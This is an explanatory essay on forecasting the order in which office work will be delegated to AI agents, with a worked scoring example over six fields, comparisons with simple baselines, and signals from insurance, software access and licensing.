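Kapoor and colleagues argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit AI's effects more than AI's capabilities will. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. They think such limits can change, and want researchers to ask how to make trials faster. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When leading agents tried to write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the results.

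Reports from companies support the claim that organisations are slow to adapt. *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) reports executives' view that most companies have given workers AI tools without working out what to do next. In He and colleagues' study, output per developer changed little when the company announced its goal, rose by about 12 percent when a developer began using AI, and then grew as the developer used it more. The company took ten months to double its output, even with no limit on spending for AI tools.

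But capable agents may need less reorganisation than earlier technologies did. Many factories did not get the full benefit of electric motors until they had new buildings, while an agent can work with the files, software and email a firm already has. More capable agents could also remove the need to fit AI between human steps. Demirer, Horton and colleagues suggest that AI might enter tutoring as a tutor that handles the whole session, so nobody would have to separate the preparation from the conversation.

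*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) gives evidence for both sides. Executives described teams of two or three people who quickly finished projects that had occupied dozens of people for months. These teams didn't wait for their companies to reorganise. But their success led to infighting and disputes over how to coordinate work, and it hadn't made the companies as a whole much more productive. This evidence is anecdotal, and executives are likely to mention the very successful teams.

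He and colleagues offer a more direct test, because developers at the same company worked on both old and new code. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in codebases started since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase small enough to be due to chance. The developers had the same tools in both cases, so existing systems seem to matter. There is also little sign that better models overcame the problem. Developers who used AI didn't clearly gain more than those who didn't after any of three major model releases. But few developers were still working without AI by then, and the comparison can't detect improvements that reached everyone at once. The study also ended in April 2026, so it doesn't cover the more capable agents released since.

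The need for organisational change probably affects how fast automation spreads more than which jobs it reaches first, because almost every large employer has old systems and departments that must agree. It can still affect the order when one task needs more people's consent than another. Mollick calls AI a "single-player" technology, since one person can direct many agents but a company has no comparable way to combine everyone's work. A programmer can delegate a bug fix in an afternoon, but the claims, legal and IT departments may all have to agree before an agent can approve insurance claims, even if its decisions are equally easy to check.

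## How can these patterns be turned into a forecast that can be scored?

Forecasters can test these patterns by writing down a ranking of kinds of work, and how it will be scored, before anyone knows the result. A simple rule can be hard to beat. In the illustrative example below, a ranking based on five features matches the observed order of six office fields less well than a rule that puts software first and treats the rest as equal.

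### How to write the forecast

A usable procedure has seven steps:

1. Choose what to rank. Tasks are better than industries or occupations wherever data on tasks exist, and desk work should have its own ranking, because any index looks good if it only has to separate programmers from roofers.
2. Define delegation by a threshold that someone can measure.
3. Score each task on the features that are supposed to matter, without looking at adoption data.
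4. Fix the weights and turn the scores into a ranking.
5. Attach a probability to each claim that one task will move before another.
6. Name the date and the data source for judging, with a fallback in case the source disappears.
7. Publish all of this, along with the simple forecasts it has to beat.

The threshold should describe what people do, since an agent may be capable of work that nobody lets it finish. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. A forecaster could count a task as delegated once the user is only an approver or observer in at least half of a random sample of completed cases.

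Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño (2026), in *The Delegation Divide*, followed several of these steps to answer a different question: how much of each task an agent could do. Two Claude models rated all 18,796 tasks in the US government's database on a four-level scale. At the top level, a person only assigns the work and accepts the result. The researchers registered their scoring instructions on 21 October 2026, before the main run, and recorded a digital fingerprint of the file, a code that changes if even one character is altered. Their program would not run if the fingerprint didn't match.

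Their results show why such details need fixing in advance. A forecaster who can choose the model and the wording afterwards has plenty of room to improve the result. One of the models, Claude Sonnet 5.5, judged that agents could take over at least a substantial part of the work in 38 percent of 1,500 sampled tasks. The figure rose to 57 percent when a standard introduction told the model that it was a coding agent with tools. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink also cite a test in which three models applied the same instructions for rating exposure and agreed on only 57 to 73 percent of the labels.

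Human and model ratings also differed on where full delegation begins. Of 50 tasks that human raters considered fully delegable, the models' combined rating put 42 one level lower. Most of the disagreement was about whether somebody still has to check the result, so whoever sets the threshold has to specify whether tasks that need checking count as fully delegable.

No data source is ideal for judging the forecast. Anthropic plans to extend its study of tool calls but has given no date. Anyone can recalculate the Agentic Adoption Index as people publish more instruction files, although the files come mostly from early adopters. The recalculation would have to use the same model to compare the texts, because the occupation scores changed when Lee and colleagues switched models (the new scores had a correlation of 0.91 with the old ones). Product changes can also distort task counts. According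 to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026), Claude Code splits coding work into smaller requests that count as separate tasks, so the count could rise without anyone delegating more work.

### Six office fields, scored

The example uses fields instead of tasks because Anthropic published shares of tool calls only for fields. Each field gets a score from 1 to 5 on each of five features, and a higher score always means that early delegation is more likely. A 5 for error cost, for instance, means that errors do little harm. The scores are illustrative and based on judgement rather than measurement.

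| Field | Cost of trial | Ease of checking | Error cost | Digital access | Legal freedom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 | **24** |
| Data analysis | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | **21** |
| Customer service | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | **19** |
| Sales | 4 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | **17** |
| Finance | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 3 | **15** |
| Legal work | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | **10** |

The equally weighted totals give the forecast order. The observed order comes from Anthropic's February 2026 count. SMEPilot (2026) lists the shares for five of the fields, and SaaStr's *AI Agents in Sales and Finance Aren't Behind*, a commentary for software companies, gives the share for legal work. For each field, $d$ is the difference between its forecast and observed ranks.

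| Field | Forecast rank | Share of tool calls | Observed rank | $d$ | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 1 | 49.7% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Data analysis | 2 | 3.5% | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Customer service | 3 | 2.2% | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| Sales | 4 | 4.3% | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Finance | 5 | 4.0% | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Legal work | 6 | 0.9% | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 16. With $n$ fields and no ties, the rank correlation is

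$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 16}{6 \times 35} = 1 - \frac{96}{210} = 0.54$$

This is weak evidence of any skill. Of the 720 possible orders of six fields, 107 would score at least this well, so a random ranking would do so about one time in seven. To be significant at the 5 percent level, a correlation has to reach 0.886. Only 12 orders score that high and another 12 score equally far in the opposite direction, together 3.3 percent of the total. At the next possible correlation, 0.829, the share is 5.8 percent. A significant forecast could therefore differ from the actual order by only one swap of neighbouring fields, or by two such swaps with no field in common. With 30 tasks instead of six fields, a correlation of about 0.36 would be enough, which is another reason to rank tasks.

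The result also depends on the weights. In the second and third rows of this table, one feature counts for half of the total and each of the other four counts for an eighth.

| Weights | Forecast order | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | software, data, customer service, sales, finance, legal | 0.54 |
| Half on ease of checking | software, customer service, data, finance, sales, legal | 0.43 |
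| Half on error cost | software, data, sales, customer service, finance, legal | 0.71 |

If every feature has a positive weight, no set of weights can score above 0.71. Data analysis scores at least as high as sales on every feature, and customer service at least as high as finance, so the forecast always ranks both pairs in the wrong order. Either the feature scores are wrong, the list omits an important feature, or tool calls are a poor measure of delegation.

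Counting tool calls instead of tasks may well be the problem. If the average sales task took 8 percent more calls than the average finance task, finance would have more tasks than sales. The example also leaves out back-office automation, which accounts for 9.1 percent of calls, because it overlaps with other fields. The same forecast would score 0.94 against the earlier table of observed order, which puts data analysis second and doesn't separate sales, finance and customer service. The choice of data source affects the score here more than any of the changes in weights.

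Probabilities make the test more informative because forecasters can show which parts of the ranking they trust. The six fields form 15 pairs. If a forecaster gives probability $p$ to the claim that one field in a pair will rank above the other, the penalty is $(p-o)^2$, where $o$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who always answers 50 percent gets an average penalty of 0.25. The equal-weight forecast has 11 pairs right and four wrong, so assigning 80 percent to each of its claims would give an average penalty of 0.20.

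### Can the forecast beat a simple rule?

The simplest competing forecast puts software first and the other five fields in a tie for second. The tied fields each get the average of the places they occupy, which is 4. The shortcut formula above doesn't work with ties, but the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks is 0.65, higher than the 0.54 from the five features. This simple rule also does better on probabilities. A forecast that gave software an 80 percent chance in each of its five pairs, and 50 percent to each field in the other pairs, would have an average penalty of 0.18.

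Software therefore accounts for most of the five-feature forecast's success. Across the other five fields, the forecast's correlation is only 0.20. Since we already know that software came first, a new forecast should leave it out, or at least report a separate result for the other fields.

An existing exposure index is a harder baseline to beat. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's index of what agents could do has a correlation of 0.69 with observed Claude use across occupations. That figure includes manual work, which makes the ranking easier. Among desk jobs, the main version of the index often can't rank one occupation above another, because 13 occupational groups tie at the maximum score, including payroll clerks, database designers and telephone salespeople.

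A finer version of the index, which estimates the share of working time an agent could take over, does separate them. It gives 79 percent for telephone salespeople, 73 for accounting associates, 65 for database designers and 63 for one group of customer information workers. If these groups stand for sales, finance, data analysis and customer service, the index reproduces the observed order of those four fields. But a telephone salesperson could also represent customer service, and a database designer isn't a data analyst, so the forecaster has to choose which occupations represent each field before seeing the result.

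Another rival method is to assume that current growth will continue. This can fail badly when a field starts from almost nothing. In the earlier invented example, the number of lawyers grew from 100 to 10,800 in six months at OpenAI's growth rates for Codex, while the number of engineers grew from 10,000 to 50,000. Another six months at the same rates would give about 1.2 million lawyers and 250,000 engineers. Hardly anyone would believe a forecast that put legal work ahead of software.

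Trends also reverse. On Anthropic's chat service, people had come to hand Claude whole tasks more often than they worked through them with it, but Anthropic (2026) found that this had reversed by November 2025. Extrapolation can still work over short periods for a field that already has many users. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that the share of GitHub projects with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, so it was reasonable to expect more growth in software. But a share that keeps doubling soon reaches its ceiling, so a fair rival forecast would use an S-curve.

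In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, Anthropic found that close to six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their work in a year. Expectations about the pace of progress were very similar across groups, so they give little help in predicting which kind of work AI autonomy will spread to first.

### Why does a forecast made after the result prove little?

Someone who already knows the order can adjust the scores until they fit. The example has 30 scores and only six ranks to match. Suppose its author raises sales by one point on every feature except legal freedom, and finance by one point on ease of checking. They also lower customer service by one point on every feature except legal freedom, and data analysis by one point on digital access. These ten small changes raise the correlation from 0.54 to 0.94. Each is easy to defend. For example, sales teams do keep digital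 records, and customer service can be hard to check because a polite reply may still be wrong.

The original scores match the earlier table of observed order well, but that can't count as a successful prediction either, because the scores came after the evidence on where people use agents.

SaaStr's commentary is a good example of an explanation that sounds convincing but came after the data. It attributes software's lead to code that is ready for an agent to read and results that are quick to check. It says customer support succeeded for the same reasons, while sales and finance lag because their data are scattered and their results take longer to judge. But customer service had a smaller share of Anthropic's tool calls than either sales or finance, so a forecaster who had made the same argument beforehand would have had to count customer service as a miss.

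Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño registered four predictions and had to report that two failed. They predicted that their index would have a correlation of between 0.40 and 0.80 with earlier exposure measures, and said in advance that a higher correlation would mean the index added little to those measures. The correlations were 0.93 and 0.89. They also predicted that middle-income countries would use AI less than their mix of jobs suggests, but found no sign of this. Without the registration, they could have presented the 0.93 as evidence that the index was valid.

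### How much weight does history deserve?

Steam, electricity and computing are a biased sample because all three succeeded. A technology that found a niche with cheap inputs and never left it would be just as relevant, but historians are less likely to study it. This bias affects predictions of whether a technology will spread more than predictions of the order in which it spreads. Historians also identified the niches in hindsight. In 1720, an observer could have named either coal mines or Cornish metal mines as the steam engine's niche and drawn opposite conclusions about how the price of fuel affected adoption. Much of the evidence also compares counties, factories or industries, which are only proxies for tasks.

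A rough calculation shows how little three cases can prove. Suppose 80 percent of successful technologies would appear to fit the cheap-input hypothesis if it were true, and half would if it were false, because historians can choose which input to look at. Each fit then multiplies the odds in favour of the hypothesis by 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, and each miss multiplies them by 0.2/0.5, or 0.4. Three fits would multiply the odds by about 4, but two fits and a miss would multiply them by only 1.02. Computing fits only if the cheap input is taken to be data rather than computing time, so that choice determines whether the three cases support the hypothesis or barely change its odds.

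People who rely on history can reply that this calculation treats each technology as a single analogy, when each provides many tests of a mechanism. For example, the advantage of being near cheap coal should have shrunk as engines burned less of it, power-intensive industries should have gained most near hydroelectric plants, and people should have gone on reading handwritten cheques. The evidence supports all three predictions, any of which could have failed even if the technology succeeded.

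This is a good reply that supports the mechanisms, but it doesn't show how strong they will be for AI. We can't use eighteenth-century coal prices to decide whether error cost should count twice as much as digital access in 2027. History is therefore most useful for choosing which features to score, and the weights should come from evidence about AI. Firms can also test the mechanisms within AI, for instance with the experiment on automatic checks described earlier.

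### What moves next when the first constraint eases?

A ranking based on today's obstacles will go out of date as people remove them. To predict which fields will follow as that happens, forecasters can learn more from each field's lowest score, and what would raise it, than from its total score, because a high score on one feature can hide a serious obstacle on another.

| Field | Lowest score | What might raise it |
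|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 3 (checking) | tests that catch wrong conclusions as well as faulty code |
| Customer service | 3 (error cost) | limits on the refunds and promises an agent can make |
| Sales | 2 (checking) | quick evidence that the agent's work led to the sale |
| Finance | 2 (error cost) | limits on payments, or a supplier that covers losses |
| Legal work | 1 (error cost and law) | insurance, and permission to act without a lawyer |

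If checking became easy enough that every field scored at least 4 on it, the lowest score for sales would rise from 2 to 3. The lowest score for finance would stay at 2 because errors there would still be expensive. We would then expect delegation to speed up more in sales than in finance. Better digital access alone wouldn't change any field's lowest score.

Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's ratings suggest that access matters more than this. They used models to record four possible barriers to full delegation, which can overlap: physical work, legal accountability, the need for personal trust, and access to systems, data or places that an agent wouldn't normally reach. In all four groups of office occupations, access was the most common barrier, affecting 64 to 74 percent of the work. The groups differed much more in their other barriers.

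| Occupations | Accountability | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical workers | 11% | 18% |
| Managers | 36% | 52% |
| Professionals | 45% | 50% |

If companies open their systems to agents, clerical work should therefore shift to agents before professional work, which would often still need a signature or a personal relationship. The models also rated full delegation most likely for tasks that take a person about 12 minutes, so short, self-contained clerical tasks are good candidates for early delegation. This prediction rests on language models' judgments, but it can be tested.

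### Signs that a field is about to move

Easier checking is one sign to watch for. A scoring rubric lists what a good result must contain, and an AI grader can apply it to work that has no single correct answer. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink already allow for such methods when they rate how easily a task can be verified. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño's study offers some evidence that graders can work. Claude Opus 5.5 rated 300 tasks using a web search and the same written instructions as the human raters, and its agreement with them was 0.86, where 1 is perfect. But Sonnet's agreement fell from 0.85 to 0.61 when it received the introduction about being a coding agent. A convincing sign would be an AI grader of contracts or sales calls that agrees with experts however the request is worded, and that firms use to accept or reject real work.

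New software access is easier to observe. SaaStr cites a finding that 46 percent of organisations consider integration with existing systems their main difficulty in deploying agents. It expected most leading suppliers of customer-record software to offer built-in tools for agents by mid-2026. If lack of access was limiting delegation in sales, delegation should have accelerated once these tools arrived. The number of Codex users in sales grew rapidly in the six months to August 2026, but it grew just as fast in recruiting, so something more general, such as the new desktop app, may explain both. A better test would compare firms whose supplier opened its system early with similar firms whose supplier waited.

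Insurance terms show how others price an agent's mistakes. Before insurers began to mention AI in their policies, an ordinary policy might have covered a firm's losses from work it delegated to an agent. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reported in August that insurers seemed to be preparing to exclude AI risk. Cyber insurers were also rewriting their policies to deal with agents, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Claims Journal, 2026).

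An insurance exclusion for AI leaves the loss with the firm that delegates, so it should slow delegation in finance and legal work more than in marketing. But a forecaster can learn little from a blanket exclusion about which field comes next. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over coverage and points out that businesses already use AI for jobs as different as drafting marketing material and screening job applicants. Saini (2026), in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*, reported in October that John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, called for a more nuanced approach and warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty".

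There was a sign in the other direction the same month. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reported that Harbor, a San Francisco start-up, had raised 10 million dollars to monitor companies' agents, block harmful actions and cover the remaining risk with its own money. Combining a check with insurance could lower both the chance of an uncaught error and the customer's loss. But 10 million dollars is tiny compared with the losses large firms could suffer. The price of such insurance would be more informative than its existence. If an insurer charged much less to cover an agent that handles invoices than one that reviews contracts, it would be risking its own money on a ranking of those tasks.

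Licensing decisions are rarer but more specific, because they usually concern a particular task. The most relevant ones allow software to give a result without a professional's approval, as the US Food and Drug Administration did for one kind of eye screening in 2018. Forecasters should write down in advance how such a decision would change their scores. For example, if a regulator let agents review contracts without a lawyer and an insurer agreed to cover the mistakes, legal work could go from 1 to 4 on both error cost and legal freedom. That would raise its total from 10 to 16, one point ahead of finance.
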